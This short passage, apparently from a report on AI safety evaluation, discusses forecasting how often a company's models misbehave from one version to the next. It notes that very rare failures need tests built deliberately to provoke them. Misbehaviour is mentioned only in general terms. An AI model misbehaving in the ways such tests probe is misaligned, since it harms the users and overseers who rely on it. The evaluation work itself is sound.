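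The forecast rates are most useful when a fairly common misbehavior becomes much more or less frequent from one of a company's models to the next. When the change is small, using the previous model's rate as the forecast has worked about as well. For failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, a company needs tests that deliberately try to cause them.
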